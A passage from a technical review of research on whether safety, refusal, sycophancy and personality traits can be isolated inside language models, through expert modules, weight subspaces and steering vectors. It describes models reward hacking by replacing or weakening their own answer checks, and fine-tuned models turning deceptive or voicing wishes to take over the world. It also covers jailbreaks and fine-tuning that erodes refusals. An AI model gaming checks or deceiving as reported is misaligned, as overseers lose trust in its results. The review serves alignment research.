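| Better math expert swapped in | +13.0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Better code expert swapped in | −0.4 | +16.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | +1.9 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Safety expert added last | −0.3 | +1.6 | −0.2 | +19.1 | −1.9 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Math expert added first | +34.3 | +8.4 | −4.3 | +18.2 | −5.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 |

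The first two rows show recombination working as intended, because a developer can improve mathematics or code with little loss on the other scores. These include the safety score, which averages five tests of how the model handles harmful requests. Safety training targets a behavioral trait, refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, and the safety expert changed the other scores by less than two points.

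The last row is very different. Adding a math expert to the original model raised the safety score by 18 points, about as much as the safety expert did later. The training examples seem to be the main cause. In an earlier phase of the math expert's training, using only math examples reduced safety from 51.3 to 43.2, while mixing in general instruction data gave a safety score of 72.7. As the gradient formula predicts, a trait can change when the examples for another trait also train it, even if the modules are separate.

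The combined model had an average score of 49.1, compared with 47.8 for retraining a dense model on all four domains and 50.5 for a more compute-intensive retraining that also repeated part of the pre-training. However, the combined model's chat score was 38.7, down from 48.9 in the original model. The chat score after the more compute-intensive retraining was 43.2.

Too much separation in training can also hurt performance. Merging five completely independent models as experts gave better math scores (62.1 against 56.2) but worse knowledge scores (23.9 against 28.4). Averaging the weights of independently trained models that had received extra pre-training on their domains gave an almost useless model, which scored 6.5.

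The most important result for behavioral traits is that freezing the shared weights while each expert trains, as *FlexOlmo* does, failed in post-training. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with the shared weights frozen and 46.4 when the embeddings and output layer could change. In reinforcement learning on math, the model made no progress until attention could change too. Morrison and colleagues suggest that pre-training mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward layers can store, while post-training changes broader behavior, including what the model attends to. Their method lets the shared weights change in each separate run and then averages them. Swapping an expert therefore probably also changes some weights that every token uses, though the effect looks small in the first two rows of the table.

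### Isolating a behavior

A label such as "virology" applies to a whole document, and one such as "Thai" to almost every token in it. Honesty and sycophancy can appear in text on any subject, so dividing text by subject or document would spread them over many modules. In EMO, sycophantic answers about medicine and about law would train different pools of experts, and changing either pool would affect both sycophancy and knowledge of that subject. Labeling the behavior itself might work.

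Cloud and colleagues trained a small modular agent to move around a 5-by-5 grid, where it could end at a diamond or a ghost. They wanted it to reach diamonds, but could see which destination it reached in only some episodes. The agent had one expert for each destination. In the episodes they could see, they updated only the matching expert and trained the network that weighs the two experts to use it. They then used the diamond expert alone. With labels for 5% of episodes, it performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid ghosts when observed and to go to nearby ones otherwise.

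Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the idea to language models and reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developer did not intend. They add two sets of new neurons to a frozen model, a retain set and a forget set. The model attempts tasks with both sets active, and a monitor flags some attempts as hacks. Flagged attempts update only the forget neurons, while unflagged attempts update both sets. In parallel, they train the retain neurons alone on a related task that offers no opportunity to hack. After training, they delete the forget neurons.

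In the main experiment, a model with 8 billion weights had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value. It also returned the code that checked its answer, so it could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, or by deleting the rule that each number may appear only once. The monitor caught only the first trick. When the researchers penalized flagged attempts, the model stopped using that trick and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of attempts. With gradient routing, it used the first trick in up to 38% of attempts while the forget neurons were present. Removing these neurons reduced all cheating to almost zero. The model still solved 16 percentage points more problems than before training, about as many as with the best alternative methods.

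Routing was essential to this result. When both sets of neurons learned from every attempt, deleting one set still left about 22% hacking. The method also suppressed hacks that the monitor could not detect. Ward and colleagues think one reason is that a model already earning full reward from detected hacks has little incentive to find others. That would not explain the results of a second experiment, which trained a model with 32 billion weights on fixed examples of programming work. Half of the examples were hacks, and only a fifth of those hacks were labeled. When a prompt told the model to cheat, it did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with roughly 30% for the model before this training and 80% for a version trained without routing. Without that prompt, the differences were small, and the version without routing solved more tasks. The researchers trained each version only once.

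The method often improved the intended skill less than penalties did, possibly because some of that skill ended up in the deleted neurons. It also fails if the model cheats so consistently that no honest attempts remain to learn from, or if what the forget neurons learn from flagged hacks doesn't carry over to unflagged ones.

Even the result of zero hacks in 99 tasks may reflect a correlated response. The prompt explicitly told the model to cheat, and Ward and colleagues point out that a model that refuses isn't following the user's instructions. Their main results are rates of hacking and of solved tasks, which can't show whether the model also became less willing to follow other instructions or whether its honesty changed.

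This experiment comes closest to isolating a behavioral trait in a language model. A search found no comparable attempts to isolate sycophancy or deception, although such work may exist. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) approaches safety differently, by training experts on unsafe answers in different domains, freezing them, and then training a router on safe answers to combine them. The experts divide text by domain, and the router, which all domains use, learns to make the answers safe.

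Sycophancy and deception may be harder to isolate than reward hacking in these experiments. First, they are harder for a monitor to recognize. A monitor can detect that a test always passes, but whether an answer is dishonest depends on what the model knows, and agreeing with a user is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the model would otherwise have answered differently. Absorption may compensate for cases the monitor misses, but not for a monitor that consistently flags the wrong thing. Second, a pre-trained model may already have the behavior. Ward and colleagues froze the original weights and steered only new learning, so deleting the forget neurons removes only what that training added. Deleting them would not separate sycophancy from other traits that already depend on the same original weights, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement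 and lying use overlapping attention heads in twelve open-weight models.

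## Where refusal, safety and personality sit inside a model

The clearest divisions researchers have found in ordinary networks separate kinds of knowledge or ability, such as different languages, or grammar and arithmetic. Models acquire refusal and most other behavioral traits later, in post-training, when their weights already serve many other functions. Post-training might still store these traits separately, for example by changing the weights only in certain directions. Several methods for keeping a model safe during fine-tuning depend on this idea, using the directions that safety training changed to restrict later training.

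### Safety training and other training change the same directions

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether any such directions belong to safety alone. They examined five open dense models with 1 to 7 billion weights: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. Each model had a published base version and an aligned version, which its developers had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The alignment update is the aligned weights minus the base weights. The researchers then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 math word problems to produce a useful update, or on 4,000 harmful answers to produce a harmful one. In Llama 2, the useful update raised accuracy on a math test from 20% to 30%. The harmful update raised a harmfulness score, which another model assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, from 1.74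 to 3.41.

An update to a weight matrix changes a layer's output more in some directions than in others. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, sorts these directions by how much of the total squared change each one accounts for. To compare two updates, Ponkshe and colleagues keep the fewest directions of each that together account for a chosen fraction of its squared change. If the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$ are these directions, $k_V$ and $k_W$ in number, the mode subspace overlap is

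$$\text{MSO}=\frac{\|Q_V^{\mathsf T}Q_W\|_F^2}{\min(k_V,k_W)}.$$

The numerator sums the squared cosines of the angles between every direction of one update and every direction of the other. The overlap is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if they span the same subspace. Random subspaces of a layer with $d$ dimensions overlap by $\max(k_V,k_W)/d$ on average. If two updates each have ten directions in a layer with 100 dimensions, and they share four directions while the rest are at right angles, their overlap is 0.4, compared with 0.1 by chance.

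All pairs of updates overlapped more than random subspaces would, but the useful and harmful updates overlapped the most. If safety had its own directions, the largest overlap should be between the alignment and harmful updates, because one makes the model safer and the other makes it less safe. That pair did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any model. When base models were fine-tuned only on safe answers to risky questions, the resulting safety update overlapped most with the useful update and much less with the harmful one.

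The useful and harmful updates to the aligned models might overlap partly because both start from the same weights, while the alignment update starts from the base model. But a shared starting point can't explain the result for the models fine-tuned on safe answers, where the useful and harmful updates also started from the same weights, yet the useful update overlapped most with the safety update.

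A large overlap shows that two kinds of training use the same directions. It doesn't establish a correlated response or show whether improving one trait harms the other, because the measure ignores signs. Suppose one update adds 1 to both diagonal entries of a two-by-two weight matrix, and another adds 1 to the first entry and subtracts 1 from the second. Both change the same two output directions, so their overlap is 1. But the products of their entries are 1 and −1, which sum to zero, so a small step along one update doesn't change the trait that the other raises. This is the cancelling map from evolutionary genetics.

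### Why these look like general learning directions

To test what the directions do, Ponkshe and colleagues sorted the directions of the alignment update by size and added to the aligned model only the part of the useful or harmful update that lay along the top quarter of them. For comparison, they did the same with a random quarter of the directions. Both choices kept about the same share of the squared change. The table shows how much of the full effect of fine-tuning remained, calculated from their reported scores.

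| Model | Math gain, top directions | Math gain, random directions | Rise in harmfulness, top directions | Rise in harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

Changes along the top alignment directions usually have more effect than equally large changes along random ones, whether the training examples are useful or harmful. The researchers therefore conclude that these are general learning directions, along which any training changes the model's behavior efficiently. Results from the two smallest models support this well. In the three larger models, the top directions had a greater advantage for harmfulness than for math, so they may also carry some information specific to safety. But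 the math figures are imprecise because the scores are rounded to whole percentage points and the full gain in Qwen2.5 7B was only seven points.

They also tested whether removing the alignment directions could make fine-tuning safer. They fine-tuned the models on 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers, then removed the part of the update along the top alignment directions. Harmfulness and math accuracy fell together. Math accuracy fell faster than when the researchers removed random directions, and harmfulness fell at about the same rate. If harmfulness had its own directions, the removal should have reduced it while preserving most of the math gain.

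The changes in harmfulness don't seem to result from general damage to the models. In the two smaller Qwen models, accuracy on a broad exam stayed at 61 to 62% and 64 to 65% whichever part of the update the researchers kept, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at 3 to 4% and 5 to 6%. So a model's willingness to answer harmful requests can change while its refusal rate on harmless ones stays almost the same, though that rate was already too low to fall much.

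All these tests look for linear subspaces, so they could miss a separation that only a nonlinear method would reveal. They also used only math as the useful training, and training on creative writing or honest answers might overlap with safety more or less.

### Refusal in mixture-of-experts models

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, conclude from three open models that refusal depends on some components more than others and that no single mechanism governs it. This uneven dependence is weaker than modularity. The neurons that matter for only one kind of text are also spread unevenly, and the experts that hold most of them serve other text too. If refusal follows the same pattern, retraining the experts that matter most for it would change other functions and leave part of the refusal behavior in place.

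### How a trait vector works

Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for safety in the activations. They ran 5,000 math problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets through their models, then compared the main directions of the activations. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the math problems. But this method keeps only the directions in which activations are largest, so it could easily miss a direction that accounted for 1% of the squared activations, even if that direction separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly.

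A trait vector avoids this problem because it measures the difference between two sets of answers directly. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, computed one for each end of the five dimensions that psychologists use to describe personality, such as outgoing and solitary for extraversion. For each trait, a language model wrote five pairs of instructions, one of each pair encouraging the trait and the other discouraging it, together with 40 questions. The model under study answered half of the questions under both kinds of instruction while the researchers recorded its activations. The trait vector is the difference between the two averages,

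$$v=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x),$$

where $D^+$ contains the answers that show the trait, $D^-$ contains those that don't, and $h(x)$ is the average activation over an answer at one layer. To strengthen the trait, the researchers add $\alpha v$ to the residual stream at that layer while the model writes, with no change to the weights. A negative $\alpha$ weakens the trait. If the two averages in a layer with two neurons are $(5,2)$ and $(3,1)$, the vector is $(2,1)$, and adding it with $\alpha=0.5$ moves a token's activations from $(4,4)$ to $(5,4.5)$.

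The vectors had large effects on most traits. In Qwen2.5 7B, the outgoing vector with $\alpha=1$ raised a judge model's rating of outgoing behavior from 45 to 85 out of 100. Dependability already scored 94 without any vector and hardly changed. Self-interest rose only from 8 to 13, and Feng and colleagues attribute this small increase to safety training.

### Side effects of a single vector

Feng and colleagues measured side effects using two correlated traits, nervous and careless. The vectors for these traits have a cosine of 0.60, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 that they are at right angles. They added only the nervous vector and measured both traits.

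| Strength of the nervous vector ($\alpha$) | Nervous score | Careless score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6.6 | 1.9 |
| 0 | 13.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 45.6 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 96.8 | 18.2 |

At the highest strength, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, so the side effect was 18% of the main effect. At $\alpha=1$ it was 24%. The nervous vector moves the activations 60% as far along the careless direction as along its own, so the cosine between the two would have greatly overestimated the change in carelessness. One possible reason is that a judge's scores don't rise in proportion to the activations. An answer with a few signs of carelessness may still score close to zero.

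In another experiment, they kept the outgoing vector at a constant strength and increased $\alpha$ for the compassionate vector from 0 to 2 at the same layer. Agreeableness rose by 7.4 points and extraversion by 1.1, and they describe the two traits as causally independent. But the side effect is 15% of the main effect, not much less than for the correlated pair. It looks negligible because the main effect was also small, as agreeableness started at 91 out of 100 and had little room to rise. A change of 1.1 points is also about the size of the uncertainty in the scores, so the true side effect may be zero.

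Side effects of different vectors add up. The inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points, the nervous vector raised it by 7.7, and adding both raised it by 8.4. Feng and colleagues consider this reassuring because it makes the result predictable. But it also means a developer who adjusts many traits at once can cause a large change in a trait they didn't intend to alter, as in the leaky map from evolutionary genetics.

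The personality vectors also had some effect on safety. Without a vector, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of a standard set of about 500 harmful requests. With each of the ten vectors in turn, the figure ranged from 20.5% (consistent) to 29.8% (inventive). The careless vector raised it by 3.8 percentage points, while the nervous vector lowered it by 4.2, even though the nervous vector also makes answers more careless. A vector's side effects therefore can't be predicted from the traits it resembles. Some of these changes may be chance, because the standard error is about two percentage points if the model answered each request once.

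These experiments did not measure honesty or sycophancy. However, sycophantic agreement and lying share some attention heads, which is a reason to expect that changing one would affect the other.

### Adding two vectors at once

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, examined how trait vectors combine. They took 19 general traits, including sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and sarcasm, and tested all 171 possible pairs in Qwen3-8B. For each pair they added both vectors at layer 20 at the highest strength they used, and compared each trait's score with its score when they added its vector alone. There were three possible outcomes:

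- In a constructive pair, both traits still score at least 50 out of 100, and neither falls by more than 20 points.
- In a dominant pair, one trait still scores at least 50, and the other falls by more than 20.
- In a destructive pair, both traits fall by more than 20.

If two traits score 85 and 75 alone, the pair is constructive when they score 80 and 70 together, dominant when they score 80 and 40, and destructive when they score 45 and 40. The audit found 64 constructive pairs, 67 dominant and 40 destructive.

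The result depended on whether the model showed the traits without a vector. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if the model scores at least 70 on it unaided and the vector adds little. They call it steerable if the model scores below 70 unaided but the vector adds at least 10 points.

| Traits in the pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both natural | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
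| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 | 48 |
| Both steerable | 35 | 45 | 40 | 120 |

So a large majority of pairs did not combine cleanly, and all the destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. The researchers always added both vectors, so we can't tell how much one vector alone affects the other trait. Somberness and humor would conflict even if separate weights produced them, since one answer can hardly be both somber and humorous. The researchers also did not add random vectors of the same length for comparison, so some of the destructive pairs may show only that two strong vectors push the activations too far from their usual range.

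Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, describe how one vector can undermine another. Working mainly with Llama 3 8B, they trained classifiers to tell answers high in a trait from answers low in it, and derived a vector from each classifier. They then added the vectors at successive layers. The classifiers had learned from ordinary activations, but the vectors added at earlier layers shifted the activations at later ones. When the researchers combined separately trained vectors, the model became incoherent before its personality changed much. When they instead trained each later classifier on a mixture of ordinary and shifted activations, they could raise extraversion and neuroticism and lower agreeableness at the same time.

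The direction that represents a trait therefore depends on which other traits the researcher has already changed. Similarly, a gene's effects depend on the other genes present. The repair also resembles the one for *opaque-2* maize, since the researchers adjusted the later vectors to the earlier ones instead of separating the traits completely.

The additive side effects in the personality experiments seem to conflict with this, but those experiments added both vectors at one layer and at moderate strength. Side effects may be additive only when the changes to the activations are small.

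### Separate directions need not mean separate weights

Feng and colleagues call their personality vectors approximately orthogonal, meaning nearly at right angles to each other. The traits may therefore seem already separate, whatever the weights look like. A researcher can use the vectors to change one trait with modest side effects on others, which may be enough for a developer who never retrains the model.

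But some of the vectors are far from orthogonal. The cosine is 0.75 between calm and dependable, and 0.64 between outgoing and careless. These are large values for a language model, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly orthogonal. In 4,000 dimensions, their cosine typically differs from zero by only about 0.016. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that a network has organized two traits separately.

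Traits with orthogonal vectors can still share weights. Suppose that an early layer computes $u=wx$ from the input $x$, and that two neurons in a later layer have the activations $au$ (trait A) and $bu$ (trait B). The trait vectors in that later layer are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so a researcher can steer either trait without changing the other. If $w$, $a$, $b$ and $x$ are all 1, a gradient step of size 0.1 to increase trait A raises both $a$ and $w$ to 1.1. Trait A rises from 1 to 1.21, and trait B rises from 1 to 1.1 because it also depends on $w$. Training therefore changes trait B about half as much as trait A.

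This example also shows why the evidence from weights and the evidence from activations can both be right. Steering changes the activations that the shared weights produce, while training changes the weights themselves. Ponkshe and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that researchers can find directions that strongly influence safety behavior in a particular model at a particular layer, but they dispute that these directions form a subspace that represents safety alone and remains valid after more training.

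The location of a trait also varies between models. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B but at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model. They could steer 16 of the 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The two models also differ in size, developer and training, so this doesn't show that experts make traits harder to steer.

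### Comparison with languages and skills

In the lesion experiments on cognitive domains, the harm to other domains ranged from about 2% of the harm to the targeted domain when the target was language to about 25% when it was physical or social reasoning. The nervous vector's 18% side effect on carelessness falls within this range. The comparison is rough because the lesion figures are averages over many tasks, while the personality figure comes from one pair of traits that the researchers chose for its correlation. Adding a vector is also a different intervention from disrupting neurons.

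The results for safety are closer to those for academic subjects. Armstrong and colleagues' explanation, that text made of similar tokens trains mostly the same neurons, would apply to safety as well. Harmful requests and their answers consist of ordinary words, and whether a model refuses or helps, it has to understand the request, follow the form of a conversation and write fluent sentences. Training on safe answers would then change many of the same weights as training on math solutions, as the large overlap between the safety and useful updates suggests.

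## What happens to other traits when one is trained

Two kinds of training can change the same directions in a network without improving or harming the same traits. To measure a correlated response, researchers therefore have to train a model on one trait and test the others before and after. The closest available experiments use narrow fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model on a single kind of example and then test how it behaves on unrelated questions.

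### Insecure code and its control

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on examples of an assistant writing code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers expressed a wish to take over the world or hurt people. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment. A matched control fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Because almost any fine-tuning shifts a model's behavior somewhat, the effect of the security flaws can only be identified by comparing the two models.

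Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and measured several traits. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | Original model | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| General alignment | 91.8% | 90.4% | 77.0% |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |

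Training on insecure code reduced truthfulness by 19.5 points compared with the control, but refusals by only about one point, so the two traits don't always change together. The model's tendency to refuse might still have weakened more than the refusal rate shows. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests may be far from complying with most of them, so a modest weakening would change few of its answers.

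In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment differed substantially in which behaviors had changed. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, hallucination, discrimination and sycophancy. They counted only questions outside the subject of the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and these showed almost no misalignment. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so chance may explain some of the differences.

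They also measured refusals, because a change in refusals can look like a change in honesty. Their deception rate leaves out questions the model refuses to answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and deceives in 20 of the answers. If fine-tuning makes it refuse 50 of the questions it used to answer honestly, its deception rate rises from 20% to 40%, although it still gives 20 deceptive answers.

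### Mixtures of experts and dense models

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested 12 open-weight models. They trained each model separately on secure code and on insecure code, and repeated this with a second random seed. Each trained model then completed 240 sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table gives the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive gap means the insecure code did more harm. An asterisk marks gaps that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

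| Model | Weights (billions) | Architecture | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | Mixture of experts | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | Mixture of experts | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | Mixture of experts | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | Mixture of experts | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | Mixture of experts | 0.34 | 1.00* |
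| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | Mixture of experts | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | Mixture of experts | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | Dense | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | Dense | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | Dense | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | Dense | 0.07 | no result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | Dense | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Schreiber and Goldstein name only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B as mixtures of experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) also analyzes Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B as mixtures of experts. GPT-OSS-120B has the same design as GPT-OSS-20B. The Llama 3 models and Qwen3-4B are dense.

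Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both runs, and both are mixtures of experts. Expert routing therefore does not prevent the effects of narrow training from spreading. But the table can't show that routing promotes the spread. Seven of the 12 models are mixtures of experts, so two models picked at random would both be mixtures of experts 32% of the time. Size is also a possible explanation, because the three largest models are all mixtures of experts and the largest dense model has 70 billion weights. Where the sizes overlap, from 20 to 120 billion weights, one of four mixtures of experts and one of two dense models became misaligned, each in only one run.

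Schreiber and Goldstein think size is the main factor. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the average gap was 0.67. They acknowledge that the two largest effects or differences between model families could explain this correlation. GPT-4o's size is also an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not disclosed it. The correlation also depends on how one measures the size of mixtures of experts. Schreiber and Goldstein counted all the weights, but Qwen3-235B uses only about 22 billion of its weights for any one token, fewer than the 70 billion of the dense Llama-3.3 model that showed no misalignment. They also cite Rim and colleagues, who found that smaller mixtures of experts were less vulnerable than dense models to safety loss from fine-tuning.

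The kind of update also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix and trains only those two. At their rank of 32, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million for a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. Changing any one of these numbers alters up to 4,096 weights, so LoRA can't adjust weights one at a time. They applied it to both the shared attention layers and the feed-forward layers.

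Costa and Vicente (2026) provide a second replication in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, using two OpenAI models and two large mixture-of-experts models from the Qwen family. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, all four models scored between 96 and 100 for coherence.

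| Model | Alignment, original | Alignment, secure code | Alignment, insecure code | Coherence, secure code | Coherence, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 95.5 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 98.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 45.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 76.7 | 42.5 |

Training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models, by 21 to 52 points more than training on secure code did. In Qwen3-235B, about a third of the drop also occurred in the secure-code control, so that part came from training on code in general. The Qwen results are less certain because the answers often stopped making sense. Only 140 of the 240 answers from Qwen3.5 trained on insecure code received a valid alignment score.

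Spread to other traits doesn't require LoRA, since it also occurs in the OpenAI models, and Costa and Vicente report that OpenAI's fine-tuning service updates all the weights. OpenAI has not disclosed whether these models are mixtures of experts, so they don't help separate the effect of routing from that of size.

Costa and Vicente also fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the largest effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's study, but excluded it from their main analysis. The versions trained on secure and insecure code both answered most questions with code, and coherence fell from 96 to 28 and 7, respectively. The two studies' results may differ because of their training settings. Schreiber and Goldstein took about 40 steps with 128 examples each, while Costa and Vicente's four examples per step imply about 1,500 steps on the same dataset. Schreiber and Goldstein also excluded answers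 that consisted of code from their scores. To isolate the effect of routing, researchers would need to give a dense model and a mixture of experts of similar size the same training for the same number of steps.

### Stopping earlier

Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training to find out when misalignment appeared. In each affected run, they found the latest checkpoint whose alignment did not differ significantly from the control's, and measured how much of the skill of writing insecure code the model had learned by then. The average across these runs was 93%. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% in one run and all of it in the other after only 8 of about 40 steps. Qwen3-235B had learned 97% in one run but 75% in the other. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided measurable misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

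OpenAI's service does not give access to checkpoints, so GPT-4o was trained with 3% of the default learning rate instead. This reduced the gap from 2.38 to 0.56 and kept 98% of the skill.

A late onset fits the theory of gradient steps, in which two traits can start out independent and become linked as training changes the weights. But in two of the 13 runs in which truthfulness declined, one with DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and one with Llama-3.1-70B, it declined before the model had learned much of the task, so stopping early could not separate the decline from the learning. Truthfulness and general alignment both declined in only five of the 15 runs in which at least one did.

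Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the models system prompts, instructions placed before the conversation, that encouraged bad behavior. With a prompt telling it to be evil, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the control's 36% than to the fully trained model's 74%. With three such prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43 to 48% of the time, compared with 52 to 53% for the fully trained model and 21 to 27% for the control. Much of the change in Qwen3-235B was therefore already in the weights, though ordinary questions did not reveal it.

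The training data also affects how well early stopping works. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, general alignment declined in all of them, dense or not. The decline came early, after 39% of the learning on average, and no model could avoid it and still keep 90% of what it had learned. But reckless medical advice is harmful, and their alignment test includes questions about human safety, so much of this decline may be the trained behavior. Truthfulness, which is further from the training data, declined in seven of the 12.

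### How a narrow lesson reaches unrelated questions

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism in dense Qwen2.5 models with 32 billion weights and, for some experiments, in Phi-4. They found that the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it usually became. They then tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, hoping to find one that let a model learn the data equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. In tests with at least 200 questions, no schedule scored more than about four points out of 100 better than a run that had learned the data less well. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a broadly misaligned solution more easily than a narrowly misaligned one.

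Zhang and colleagues also recorded activations on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, before and after fine-tuning. They subtracted the earlier activations from the later ones to get the shift that training caused on each prompt. They then found the main directions of the shifts on the training prompts and used only those directions to reconstruct the shifts on the test prompts. With 128 directions, the reconstructed shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones. Training had therefore moved the activations in much the same directions on the unrelated prompts as on the training prompts.

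The more a test prompt's activations resembled those of the training prompts before fine-tuning, the more similarly fine-tuning shifted them. In a middle layer, this similarity explained 84% of the variation in how well the training directions reconstructed the shift, compared with 3% for similarity measured along random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The activation analysis did not include harmless fine-tuning as a control, so it is unclear how much of the common shift is misalignment and how much is a change of style. Even fine-tuning on the highest-voted answers from a chemistry forum caused some broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-voted ones.

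These results suggest why routing may not help. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that tokens with similar vectors get similar routing scores and so tend to go to the same experts. If unrelated questions produce activations similar to those of the training prompts, a mixture-of-experts model would probably send both to some of the same experts. This is a prediction, since Zhang and colleagues didn't test any mixture-of-experts models.

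Some of the change may also lie outside the experts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, by how much they contribute to misaligned answers in several separately fine-tuned models. The same three heads ranked in the top five in every model. If training changes those heads, choosing different experts for different subjects would not confine the change to one subject.

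Costa and Vicente consider a broader common cause, the character that a model plays. According to one theory, a language model learns to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, and post-training selects a helpful assistant from them. Fine-tuning on insecure code may then favor a malicious character, which would change the model's behavior on every subject. Costa and Vicente propose that this fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had each model play 100 different people and answer 30 questions about morality as each person, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19% of answers before fine-tuning, 48% after fine-tuning on secure code and 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code.

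Much of this change also occurs in the control, so the harmful data isn't its only cause. None of the four models lost a detectable amount of accuracy on a broad exam, so a developer who tested only knowledge after the fine-tuning would have missed the change in behavior.

Adding ordinary examples to the training data may limit the effect of training on other traits. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed unrelated conversations into training data containing harmful financial, medical and sports advice. This slightly reduced misalignment in some cases but did not eliminate it.

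### Repairing only some experts

All these experiments let training change weights throughout the model. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restricted training to chosen experts. Their method, RASA, repairs a weakness to jailbreaks, which are rewordings that get a model to answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

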